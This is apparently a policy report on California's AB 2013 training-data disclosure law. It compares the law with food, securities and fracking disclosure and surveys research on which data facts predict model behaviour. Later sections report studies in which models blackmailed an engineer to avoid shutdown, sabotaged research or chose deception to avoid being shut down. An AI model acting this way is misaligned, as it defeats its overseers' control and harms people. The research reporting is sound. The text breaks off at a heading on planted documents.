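An American food package carries two disclosures. The ingredient list names the ingredients in descending order of weight, normally without amounts. The nutrition panel, which Congress made compulsory for most packaged food in 1990, gives the calories, fat, sodium, sugar and other nutrients in a serving. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets rules for calculating serving sizes, so a shopper can compare two cereals.

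Ingredient labeling rules protect recipes. A manufacturer has to name most ingredients, but it can write "spices", "natural flavor" or "artificial flavor" without naming the substances those terms cover. Coca-Cola's American label names carbonated water, corn syrup, caramel color, phosphoric acid and caffeine, but lists the most closely guarded part of the formula only as "natural flavors". The statute also requires the government to make further exemptions where naming ingredients would cause unfair competition.

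Congress narrowed this protection where secrecy could harm consumers. Since 2006, manufacturers have had to declare major allergens, such as milk and peanuts, even when they are part of a flavouring.

California could have written AB 2013 in the same way, requiring developers to name the ordinary sources that their rivals already use and letting them give a collective name to the rest, such as "licensed medical data". The European template comes fairly close, since developers must name large public datasets but can describe little-known private ones in general terms. The summaries that developers have published for California describe nearly everything in terms as general as "natural flavour". A rule like the one for allergens would also help. It might require a developer to name any dataset in which researchers have found images of child sexual abuse, even if the developer considered its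 choice of datasets a secret.

### Did labels change what people eat?

In *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices*, Shangguan and colleagues (2019) pooled 60 studies from 11 countries, with about two million observations of what people ate or bought and what manufacturers put in their products. All were intervention studies, which measure what changes when someone introduces a label. The labels appeared on menus and at the point of sale as well as on packages.

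| Outcome | Average change with labelling |
|---|---|
| Calories that consumers took in | Down 6.6% |
| Total fat that consumers took in | Down 10.6% |
| Other unhealthy choices by consumers | Down 13.0% |
| Vegetables that consumers ate | Up 13.5% |
| Sodium in manufacturers' products | Down 8.9% |
| Artificial trans fat in manufacturers' products | Down 64.3% |

The striking results for manufacturers rest on only four estimates for sodium and three for trans fat. The researchers found no significant change in the products' calories, saturated fat or fibre. They also found no significant difference between voluntary and compulsory labels, so we can't learn much from their analysis about whether compulsion matters.

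Later research suggests that simple labels work better than numbers alone. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes* (Song et al., 2021) reviewed 156 studies of colour-coded and warning labels. Traffic-light colours raised the odds of choosing a healthier product by a factor of 1.5, and nutrient warnings raised them by a factor of 3.6. But when Pierre Dubois and colleagues (2021) tested four kinds of label in 60 French supermarkets, the effects were on average 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies.

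Chile has required black warning signs on foods high in sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories since 2016. Lindsey Smith Taillie and colleagues (2021) estimated that households then bought about 24 per cent fewer calories from foods that qualified for a warning, but only 3.5 per cent fewer calories overall. Marcela Reyes and colleagues (2020) found that the share of products over a warning limit fell from 51 to 44 per cent. The same law restricted advertising to children and sales in schools, so these changes can't be attributed to the labels alone.

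Evidence about how manufacturers respond to food labels is still uneven. Of the 39 studies in *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* (2023), 21 evaluated companies in Australia and New Zealand. It also seems to be unknown how long shoppers keep responding. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies on adult obesity*, a modelling study for England, assumed a constant effect over time because there was no evidence on whether the effect changes.

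Trans fat labelling is probably the clearest success. The FDA made manufacturers list trans fat from 2006, and many replaced the oils that contained it. Federal researchers found that its level in the blood of white American adults fell by 58 per cent between 2000 and 2009. Some cities were also banning it in restaurants, so the label wasn't the only cause. But the label gave manufacturers an unusually clear target, because they could reduce a single number to zero, and they had other oils to use.

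Nearly all of this evidence concerns nutrition panels and similar labels, but supporters of California's law compare its training data summary to an ingredient list. A nutrition panel describes the finished food, so the nearest equivalent for a chatbot would be a standard set of test scores, which is roughly what xAI says consumers want. There is much less evidence that ingredient lists change what people eat, although they clearly matter to people with allergies.

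### What makes securities disclosure credible

Securities law is a closer match in one respect, because much of the disclosure it requires is prose that a company writes about itself. The law has several ways to make that prose useful to readers.

Securities law has a materiality filter that AB 2013 lacks. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court said that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important in deciding how to vote, and courts apply a similar test to decisions to buy or sell shares. For an event that may never happen, such as a merger, they weigh both its probability and its magnitude. AB 2013 requires a developer to disclose when it first used its datasets, even if nobody would consider the date important.

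Independent accountants also audit a listed company's financial statements, and a federal board inspects the accountants. The audit doesn't cover most of the narrative, including the "risk factors" in which a company describes what could go wrong. That text is policed mainly through liability. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a material falsehood in the registration document, even if the company made an honest mistake. Its directors and bankers can escape liability if they investigated with reasonable care, which gives them a reason to investigate. Investors can also sue under the main anti-fraud rule, but the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that this rule covers half-truths and not pure silence. A rule against half-truths would suit training data summaries, where a vague phrase can be literally true and still mislead.

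Securities law requires companies to file their important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but lets them black out terms that are not material and that they treat as confidential. Since 2019 they haven't needed advance permission, but they must mark each gap, and the SEC can ask for the full text. The marks show readers that something is missing, whereas readers of OpenAI's California summary can't tell which details the company left out to protect secrets and which it didn't bother to include.

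### What investors gained in 1964

Economists have argued for decades about whether mandatory securities disclosure benefits investors. George Benston (1973) studied companies before and after the 1934 law and found little sign that it had helped. A 1964 extension of the law gave researchers a better comparison. The disclosure rules had covered companies listed on stock exchanges, and Congress extended them to the larger companies whose shares dealers traded "over the counter".

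In *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (2006), Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen compared the share prices of these companies with those of similar listed companies, for which little had changed. The companies most affected by the law gained about 3.5 per cent more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. From the law's first proposal until it took effect, the estimated gain was between 11.5 and 22.1 per cent. In a shorter version of the study, Greenstone and colleagues concluded that the benefits to shareholders substantially outweighed the cost of compliance.

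These are large effects, and the shorter window makes it less likely that something else caused them. But share prices measure only shareholders' gains, some of which may have come at the expense of company insiders who could no longer exploit private information. The researchers think disclosure made managers pay more attention to shareholders' interests, so it worked partly by changing how they ran the companies. Training data summaries could similarly lead developers to avoid data they would be embarrassed to list, but only if the summaries had to be specific enough to reveal it.

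### What Anthropic and SpaceX told investors

Two AI developers filed share prospectuses in 2026, which allows a rough test of whether securities law leads developers to disclose facts about training data that AB 2013 doesn't. Anthropic's prospectus became public in October. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the prospectus's warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

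On training data, the filing seems to add mainly information about legal risk. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic writes that courts have not authoritatively settled how copyright law and open-source licences apply to model training. The company defends its use of data as fair but warns that it could still be liable. AB 2013 requires a developer to disclose whether its data include copyrighted works, not whether it had the right to use them, so the filing gives business customers useful information that the statute doesn't require. Anthropic's public notice on model training is a better source on the kinds of data used to train Claude, and mentions conversations that the company flagged for breaking its usage policy.

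SpaceX, which owns xAI, put much of its emphasis on what Grok produces. It told investors that it could lose access to some markets because of official inquiries into sexualised images, according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market access* (2026). MLex reports that SpaceX also named the EU's AI Act, which contains the European summary requirement, among the laws that create regulatory risk for xAI. SpaceX's *S-1/A* lists source code and model weights as valuable intellectual property that hackers might obtain, along with "other assets". xAI's lawyers would presumably count its datasets among those other assets.

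This pattern fits the materiality test. A copyright suit can cost shareholders more than a billion dollars, as Anthropic's settlement with authors did. The proportion of medical text in a model's training data probably won't affect the share price, though it may matter a good deal to a patient. Securities law therefore can't replace AB 2013, even for the few developers that sell shares to the public.

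### A securities disclosure that failed

The conflict minerals case is the best precedent for arguing that a disclosure duty can go too far. In 2010 Congress tried to cut off money to armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) by making companies that report to the SEC investigate whether the gold, tantalum, tin or tungsten in their products came from the DRC or a neighbouring country. Companies that couldn't rule out a link to armed groups had to declare, in a report and on their websites, that the products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

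Manufacturers sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for them in 2014 and 2015. In the second decision, Judge Randolph read *Zauderer* as covering only advertisements and labels at the point of sale, which excluded a statement on a company's website. He also held that the requirement failed even intermediate scrutiny, because the government had only speculated that it would reduce violence. The SEC had estimated that initial compliance would cost companies $3 billion to $4 billion. Some companies had reportedly stopped buying from the region, putting miners out of work and driving some of them towards the rebels.

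He added that the required phrase would fail under *Zauderer* too. He called "conflict free" a metaphor that assigned moral responsibility for a war, and said the law made a company "confess blood on its hands". Judge Sri Srinivasan dissented. He thought the rule was much like requiring a company to say where a product's materials come from, and that nobody considers such a requirement a serious free speech problem.

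xAI can use the first two reasons. AB 2013 also requires a statement on a website, and California also lacks hard evidence of the benefits. The decision doesn't bind the Ninth Circuit, however, which has since treated some climate reports as commercial speech even though companies don't attach them to a sale. California's aim is also easier to achieve. Congress needed a long chain of events to follow from its rule, from a website in Ohio to a militia in Congo, while California mostly needs buyers to learn something about the product. Judge Randolph stressed the SEC's own admission that the minerals rule had a humanitarian purpose and was not meant to benefit investors.

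The third reason barely applies to AB 2013, since developers choose their own words. The court also struck down little besides the phrase. Arnold & Porter's *DC Circuit Reaffirms Its Decision on SEC's Conflict Minerals Rule* (2015) notes that the original decision largely upheld the rest of the rule, so companies still had to trace their minerals and report on them. If the Ninth Circuit objects to one of the twelve topics, it could similarly strike down that topic and leave the rest of the law in place.

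The judges' doubts about the benefits have held up fairly well. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in the eastern DRC.

### Fracking, where companies could opt for secrecy

In hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, a company pumps water, sand and chemicals underground at high pressure to release oil or gas. From 2010, American states began requiring companies to disclose the chemicals, usually on a public website called FracFocus. Most states let companies withhold trade secrets. The Environmental Protection Agency analysed about 39,000 disclosures from 2011 to early 2013 and found that companies had claimed secrecy for at least one ingredient in more than 70 per cent of them, and for about 11 per cent of all the ingredients they recorded.

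Kate Konschnik and Archana Dayalu (2016) found that the withholding rate later rose, but also found a partial remedy. Companies buy their chemicals in branded products, so a form that lists each product's ingredients reveals its recipe. When a company could list all the chemicals in a well without linking them to products, it withheld them about a quarter as often. A developer could likewise list its data sources alphabetically, without revealing how much it took from each or which skill each one improved. This would protect the mixture, but not the name of a single valuable supplier.

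Despite the gaps, disclosure seems to have reduced pollution. *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure* (2023), by Pietro Bonetti, Christian Leuz and Giovanna Michelon, compared river water before and after states introduced their requirements. Levels of several salts associated with fracking fell. Companies also had fewer spills and used fewer hazardous chemicals. The researchers think public pressure was the main reason, since local newspapers and environmental groups could now link companies to the chemicals they used. States tightened other drilling rules in the same years, which makes the effect of disclosure harder to isolate, but the result suggests that incomplete disclosure can still be useful.

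Another study, *Learning by Viewing?* (2018) by T. Robert Fetter and colleagues, supports xAI's case. Pennsylvania's regulators had full records of the chemicals in each well before the public did, so the researchers could see how companies behaved once their rivals' choices became public. Companies started to copy the chemical mixtures of productive wells, and those that chose carefully whom to copy got more out of their own wells. The most productive companies, whose ideas were copied most, then experimented less. Trade secret law exists to prevent this harm, and the study is better evidence of it than anything xAI has put before Judge Bernal.

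The fracking comparison applies only partly to AB 2013. The fracking forms gave each chemical's share of the fluid, and anyone could look up how much gas the well produced, so a rival had both the recipe and a good measure of the result. A training data summary written in general terms doesn't give a rival the exact mix of data. If California required separate counts for every dataset, the comparison would be much closer.

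### Who reads disclosures?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, the best-known critics of mandatory disclosure, argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that it fails in most of the areas where governments use it, from mortgages to medical consent. Legislators like it because it seems to solve a problem without costing the state much or banning anything. But the forms accumulate, and ordinary people have neither the time nor the expertise to use them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think simplifying the forms doesn't help much, because the decisions themselves are complicated.

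There is good evidence that consumers rarely read fine print. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen (2014) tracked the browsing of about 48,000 households on the sites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those left before they could have read much of it. Training data summaries are unlikely to attract many more readers, since developers tend to put them on pages for legal notices.

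Well-known disclosure successes can also look weaker when researchers re-examine them. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20 per cent after Los Angeles made restaurants display hygiene grades. Daniel Ho and colleagues (2019) later attributed the apparent improvement to an unusual salmonella outbreak in the years before the grades, and found no convincing evidence that the grades had helped.

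Defenders of disclosure reply that critics focus on the wrong readers. Few people read a prospectus, but analysts do, and share prices reflect what they find. Mowshowitz (2026) shows how this can work for AI in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading published two days after the filing appeared. He called most such filings "repetitious boilerplate" but thought the parts that count still deserve attention. Companies read disclosures too. A food manufacturer that learns from competitors' labels that it has the worst figure in its category may change its recipe before any shopper complains.

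This reply works well for securities and trans fat, but less well for AB 2013 as developers have applied it, because experts need detail and the published summaries have very little. Tyler Johnston could use Anthropic's summary to show that it was missing dates, but he couldn't use it to tell a hospital whether Claude had learned from reliable medical texts. Relying on rivals to read the summaries also creates a problem. When one biscuit maker copies another's switch to healthier oil, everyone gains except perhaps the first company, but xAI is suing to prevent rivals from copying its sources. California's best answer to Ben-Shahar and Schneider is to make the summaries detailed enough for specialists, despite the trade secret risk.

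### Where the comparisons break down

Food labels and securities disclosures were useful largely because readers could look beyond a single document and compare companies, and because somebody could check the figures.

| Disclosure | Unit | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition panel | Amount in a serving | Anyone can buy the food and send it to a laboratory |
| Company accounts | Dollars, under common accounting rules | An independent auditor |
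| Fracking chemicals | Share of the fluid by weight, with a standard code for each chemical | Partial: regulators and residents can test nearby water |
| AB 2013 summary | No fixed unit | Nobody checks routinely |

The lack of a unit is the easiest gap to close. California could define a data point as a token for text and a single file for images, much as the FDA defined a serving of cereal. The choice would be somewhat arbitrary, and token counts would still differ somewhat because companies' tokenizers divide text differently, but figures would no longer vary a thousandfold with the method of counting.

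Training data disclosures are harder to check than food labels. The FDA can sample a food and act if it contains over 20 per cent more sodium or sugar than the label states. Outsiders can't test a finished model this way, though they can make rough estimates of its training data from its tokenizer. Someone would have to inspect the developer's records, and AB 2013 doesn't provide for that unless the Attorney General investigates.

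The comparison with ingredient labels is weakest on the link between input and effect. Decades of research connect sodium with blood pressure, so a doctor can use the number on a packet to advise a patient. A gram of salt also has roughly the same effect in soup as in bread. The effect of training data depends much more on how developers filter it and what training follows. Hugging Face's experiments with FineWeb produced noticeably different models from the same public source by changing only the filter, and post-training can change a model's behaviour without any change to its pre-training data. Two developers could therefore publish identical summaries for chatbots that give a patient very different advice.

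## Which facts about training data help outsiders anticipate a model's behaviour?

If two chatbots with the same published summary of training data can give a patient very different advice, a better summary would need facts whose effects on a model's behaviour are easier to predict. Researchers look for such facts by training several models that differ only in their data. Training one model can take 20,000 processor hours, so most of these models are far smaller than Grok or ChatGPT, and the results are only a rough guide to how commercial products behave.

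Outsiders may want to predict a model's knowledge, such as whether it can state the right dose of a drug. They may also want to predict its conduct, such as whether it takes political sides or helps someone who asks how to make a poison. A model can refuse to give information that it is able to provide, so a fact about training data that predicts knowledge may be useless for predicting conduct.

### The names of datasets

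When a developer names a public dataset, other people can inspect it, and what they find is relevant to every model trained on it. Outsiders learned this way about the child abuse images in LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to pictures on the web that anyone could download. According to 404 Media, Stability AI helped fund the dataset, and the image generator Stable Diffusion used it.

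Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) by hashing. A program turns each image into a short code and compares it with the codes of known abuse images, so the researcher doesn't have to look at the pictures. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the audit covered only a subset of the files. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024), the audit still found more than 3,000 suspected images, about a third of which were confirmed.

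The Stanford team could then say who needed to act. According to Fortune (2023), it asked everyone who had built datasets from LAION-5B to delete or clean them, and asked websites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion. LAION later re-released LAION-5B with thousands of links removed.

The audit established what was in the dataset, but not what a model trained on it would produce. Fewer than one in a million links led to suspected images, and a developer could have filtered them out before training. But anyone who saw the dataset's name in a summary would know what to test for. The name of a private collection is much less useful, because outsiders can't inspect the collection.

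### How often a subject appears

Pre-training adjusts a model's numerical parameters slightly each time a fact appears in the data. A fact that appears thousands of times has a strong effect on them, but the effect of a rare fact can get lost because the same parameters also have to store everything else.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured how a model's accuracy on quiz questions varies with the number of training documents that cover the answer. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, for example, the researchers counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when ten documents covered the answer, and over 55 per cent when 10,000 did. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so those questions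 weren't simply harder. When the researchers retrained a smaller model without the relevant documents for some questions, its accuracy fell sharply on the questions that many documents had covered, which suggests that it had been learning the answers from them.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested newer models. They asked 38 of them for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked nearly 9,000 references against library databases. For 16 models of known size, this formula fitted the scores best:

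*quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)*

Here *P* is the model's size in billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), *S* is the number of published works on the topic, and *σ* is a function that converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives about 0.25 on a topic with a thousand works and 0.57 on a topic with a million. Size and topic together explain 60 per cent of the variation. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. One of the researchers co-founded the checking service, but his colleagues tested it separately against human reviewers, and it never accepted a fabricated reference.

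How often a fact appears in training data predicts a model's average accuracy better than it predicts whether the model will know a particular fact. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested a small model with public training data and found it more than twice as accurate on questions with frequent answers as on those with rare ones. But in *LMEnt* (2025), a model forgot some facts that had appeared over a thousand times in training and learned some that had appeared ten times or fewer. Frequency also seems to matter less when a model works from a text it has been given. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced real names in 100 documents with invented ones and found no clear sign that the model's performance fell more when the real names had been frequent in its training data.

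*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) shows mathematically that a calibrated model will invent arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, at a rate close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training data. Arbitrary facts are those nobody can work out from a pattern, and a model is calibrated if, roughly, the probabilities it assigns match how often things are true. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If many of the species in a sample of butterflies turn up only once, the sample probably missed many more.

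*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives a minimum error rate for pre-trained models from the "singleton rate", the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a developer published the singleton rate for the birth dates of local politicians, for example, outsiders could work out a minimum error rate for its pre-trained model on that subject. Post-training can reduce false answers by teaching the model to say that it doesn't know.

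Frequency in the training data is a good guide to what a model knows, but outsiders can often estimate it without the developer's help. Smith and colleagues used a public count of scholarly works, without seeing any developer's training data. Kandpal and colleagues found that five open collections largely agreed on which facts were common and which were rare, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. The patient in Judge Bernal's example would therefore learn little from the statement "we trained on medical text", since nearly every large developer does. A summary would help more if it disclosed unusually deep coverage of one disease, such as a private collection of case notes.

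### What the developer removed

A model can't learn a fact from text that isn't in its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to keep models from learning about biological weapons. They had a language model list the key terms in 24,453 documents related to hazardous biology. A simple program then flagged any training document that contained at least two of those terms. The stricter version of the experiment removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the pre-training documents. In the milder version, a second program reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless.

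Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text. They tested the models with questions that experts had written to stand in for dangerous knowledge without being dangerous themselves. When the models couldn't see a list of possible answers, those trained on filtered text did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

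The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. The models resisted 10,000 steps of this training, while safeguards added in post-training usually fail within several hundred. The researchers admit that 10,000 steps isn't very much for a determined attacker, but the attacker would also need suitable text. The research dataset and its tests cost over $200,000 to make.

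If a developer has really removed a specialised subject from the training data, outsiders can predict with unusual confidence that the model will answer questions about it poorly, even after some tampering. This holds only when the model has no outside source of information, because the filtered models could still use hazardous information that someone put in the prompt. A chatbot with web search might therefore retrieve the information missing from its training data.

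Knowing what was removed from the training data is much less helpful for predicting how a model will behave than for predicting what it knows. When researchers have filtered out toxic text, their models have sometimes become easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise scientific knowledge because it comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude or agree to a harmful request. It may even need some examples of bad behaviour to recognise what it should avoid.

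If California accepts "to remove harmful material" as an explanation for filtering data, readers of a summary won't learn which subjects are missing. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how well it worked.

Technology may also make training data a less reliable guide to a model's knowledge. In 2026 Anthropic listed research on a method that confines hazardous knowledge to separate modules that the developer can switch off. If developers adopt it, a training data summary could truthfully mention virology papers even though the version of the model that most people use lacks the knowledge they contain.

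### The proportions of the mixture

A developer has a limited training budget, so more code in the mixture means less of something else. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how well small experiments show which mixture is best. They combined and filtered well-known public datasets in different ways to make 25 collections. They then trained models of 14 sizes on each collection, with three runs per size, or 1,050 models in total. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better model at the largest size, one billion parameters.

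Tests on models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better of two data collections about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Accuracy depended heavily on the test. Very small models were enough to predict scores on easy school science questions, but even large experiments were little help in predicting scores on some other tests. Eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes did no better with the same amount of computing.

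To repeat this for a commercial model, an outsider would need the data itself, not just percentages, because several of the 25 collections came from the same web archive and differed only in their filters. Even then, the experiment would show which of two models is likely to score higher on a set of tests, but not how either would answer a particular question. Chance also affects scores, and for some collections, repeated runs with the same data differed by around two percentage points on most tests.

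Published proportions of training data still support some broad expectations. A model trained on a lot of code can probably program, and one trained on very little Swahili will probably write it badly. But users can test both in a few minutes.

### Text about AI

Before post-training, a model's only information about AI assistants comes from what people have written about them, including science fiction and research papers about AI going wrong. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such writing affects a model's choices. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added machine-written documents, about 1 per cent of the data, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in one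 model's documents and well in the other's.

Each model then answered thousands of short questions that offered a good option and a tempting bad one, such as deceiving people to avoid being shut down. The added documents covered situations like those in about two thirds of the questions. The rest tested whether the effect would extend to situations the documents didn't cover.

| Training text about AI | Bad choices in situations the documents covered | Bad choices in other situations |
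|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large and lasting effect. After both models received the same post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on the good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text.

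A summary of training data can mislead outsiders about how a model will behave. After post-training, the model trained with millions of added stories about treacherous AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, although an outsider who knew about the stories would probably have expected it to behave worse. Tice and colleagues think early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training, but they don't have a firm explanation.

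The researchers tested small models on questions with two options and could train each model only once. Commercial developers also use much more post-training. The experiment is good evidence that text about AI can influence a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show how much of that influence remains in a finished product like Claude or Grok.

### Examples used in post-training

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from Anthropic, a commercial developer. The company had found that Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on different sets of examples and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime.

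Without the extra training, the model gave in to temptation 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples used the same kind of dilemma but the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning as well as doing the right thing, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

The assistant did the right thing in both sets, so a training data summary would probably describe them in the same words, perhaps as "synthetic examples of safe behaviour". The important difference was the quality of the explanations, which readers could judge only from the examples themselves or a detailed account of how the company made them.

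In an even less obvious dataset, the *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens of this worked as well as 85 million tokens of the examples that resembled the test. In the last step of preparing the dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent.

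Post-training data is therefore probably the best guide to how a model will behave, but only if it is described in far more detail than in any California summary. Three million tokens is a tiny part of a collection of trillions, so a summary organised by size would hardly mention it. Anthropic was studying its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that other companies' models may respond differently. But Anthropic published these details voluntarily, so developers evidently don't treat everything about post-training as a secret.

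### Political leaning

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compares the political positions of three families of open models with those in their training data. The researchers used language models to label samples from six datasets. Only about 5 per cent of the pre-training documents took a political side, but in every dataset left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones, by ratios from 1.7 to 6.3. The researchers also gave the models 239 statements from European voting guides, in many different wordings. On eight issues, such as migration and welfare, the models' positions had an average correlation of 0.88 with those in their data.

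Ceron and colleagues found that models' political views correlated with the leaning of their training data, and they call for more transparency. But the pre-training datasets resembled one another even more closely, with an average correlation of 0.96, so an outsider could have predicted a model's politics almost as well from another developer's data. Asking the model the study's 239 questions would also be easier than analysing its data. Knowing the data's leaning helps to explain a model's views more than to predict them, and the correlation doesn't prove that the data caused those views.

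Differences between languages are more informative. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that commercial models spoke more favourably of China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English. To test the cause, they further pre-trained an open model on media coordinated by the Chinese state, and its answers about China became more positive. Good Authority described an audit with GPT-5.5 that covered 38 countries whose main language has few speakers elsewhere. Answers favoured the people in power more often in the languages of countries with less free media.

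This is probably because state outlets supply much of the available text in some languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) estimates that state outlets account for up to 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur. If a developer published the share of state media in each language it supports, users could tell in which languages to be most careful. At the moment they can only guess from how free a country's press is.

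A few developers do describe how they deal with propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains how the makers of a model for European languages filtered Russian state material. They were partly responding to the Pravda network, which published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to influence AI models more than human readers. This is the sort of fact that would interest a Ukrainian or Latvian buyer. It is also the sort of explanation that California would find hardest to compel under *X Corp.*

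Training data isn't the only cause of a model's political behaviour. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* points out that Chinese rules require companies to restrict sensitive content, so a model may refuse a question that its data would have let it answer. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* adds that outsiders have difficulty separating the effects of language, training data and moderation. Even a complete list of datasets wouldn't reveal a government order to restrict a model's answers.

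### Test questions in the data

Benchmark contamination, where a model's training data includes test answers, can make the worse of two products look better. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30 of a test's 100 questions. If it can answer half of the others, it will score 65, although it would score only about 50 on new questions. A buyer comparing scores would choose it over an uncontaminated model that scored 60, even though the second model would do better on new questions.

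Outsiders can properly measure how having an answer in the training data affects a model's results only if they can search that data. *NanoKnow* sorted questions from two standard tests by whether the answers appeared in its model's training data, so it could compare the model's results on the two groups. Nobody outside xAI or OpenAI can do that for Grok or ChatGPT.

Contamination can distort tests of conduct as well. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding documents with bad examples raised the rate of bad choices from 45 to 51 per cent in situations the documents covered, but had no effect in other situations. Someone who saw only the first result would have thought the model's general character had changed.

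Anthropic found the same problem in its own products. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas that resembled its blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very unlike the test, the model misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't have that training. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that training on cases like the test is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much.

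Anthropic's dilemmas weren't copies of the test, so a search for identical questions would have missed them. A useful disclosure would have to cover close imitations of test questions too. Readers could then identify which published scores to ignore, though they couldn't use the disclosure to predict what the model knows or does.

### Ranking the facts by predictive value

The ranking below is a judgement based on these experiments. It reflects how accurately each fact predicts a model's behaviour and how easily outsiders could learn the same thing without the developer's help.

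| Rank | Predicting knowledge | Predicting conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subjects removed from the data | Post-training examples, including the reasoning in them |
| 2 | Amount of text on a subject | Documents added to show how AI should behave |
| 3 | Names of public datasets | Share of state media in each language |
| 4 | Overlap with tests of knowledge | Overlap with tests of conduct |
| 5 | Proportions of the mixture | General political leaning |

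To anticipate what a model knows, outsiders benefit most from learning what was removed from its training data, because removal has a clear effect and they have few other ways to learn about it. How often something appears in the data may matter more overall, but outsiders can often estimate that from public sources. If a developer used only public datasets, their names would be the most useful disclosure, since anyone could then measure the other facts directly. Private data and undisclosed filters prevent this for most commercial models.

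The predictions about conduct are much less reliable. Even the first fact on that list depends on details that a short summary can't convey, and the experiment with bad examples shows that a reasonable reader could predict the opposite of what happens. Anyone who wants to know whether a chatbot will deceive people still has to test it, though the data can help them decide what to test and whether to trust the score.

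AB 2013 matches neither list well. It expressly requires none of the ten facts, although "sources or owners" could cover the names of datasets, and a full answer about data cleaning would mention the subjects removed. Two of the missing facts would be fairly easy to add, namely which specialised subjects a developer tried to remove and which well-known tests it found in its data. Both concern the developer's own product, and a rival couldn't use either to learn where to buy better data.

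## What would a public summary still fail to show?

Even if California added those two facts to its list and every developer answered accurately, readers could still be badly wrong about how a model will behave. A summary describes data in bulk and by subject, but a few hundred documents can change a model, and bad examples on one subject can change its behavior on others. Researchers have also passed a trait from one model to another through data in which nobody could see the trait.

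### A few planted documents

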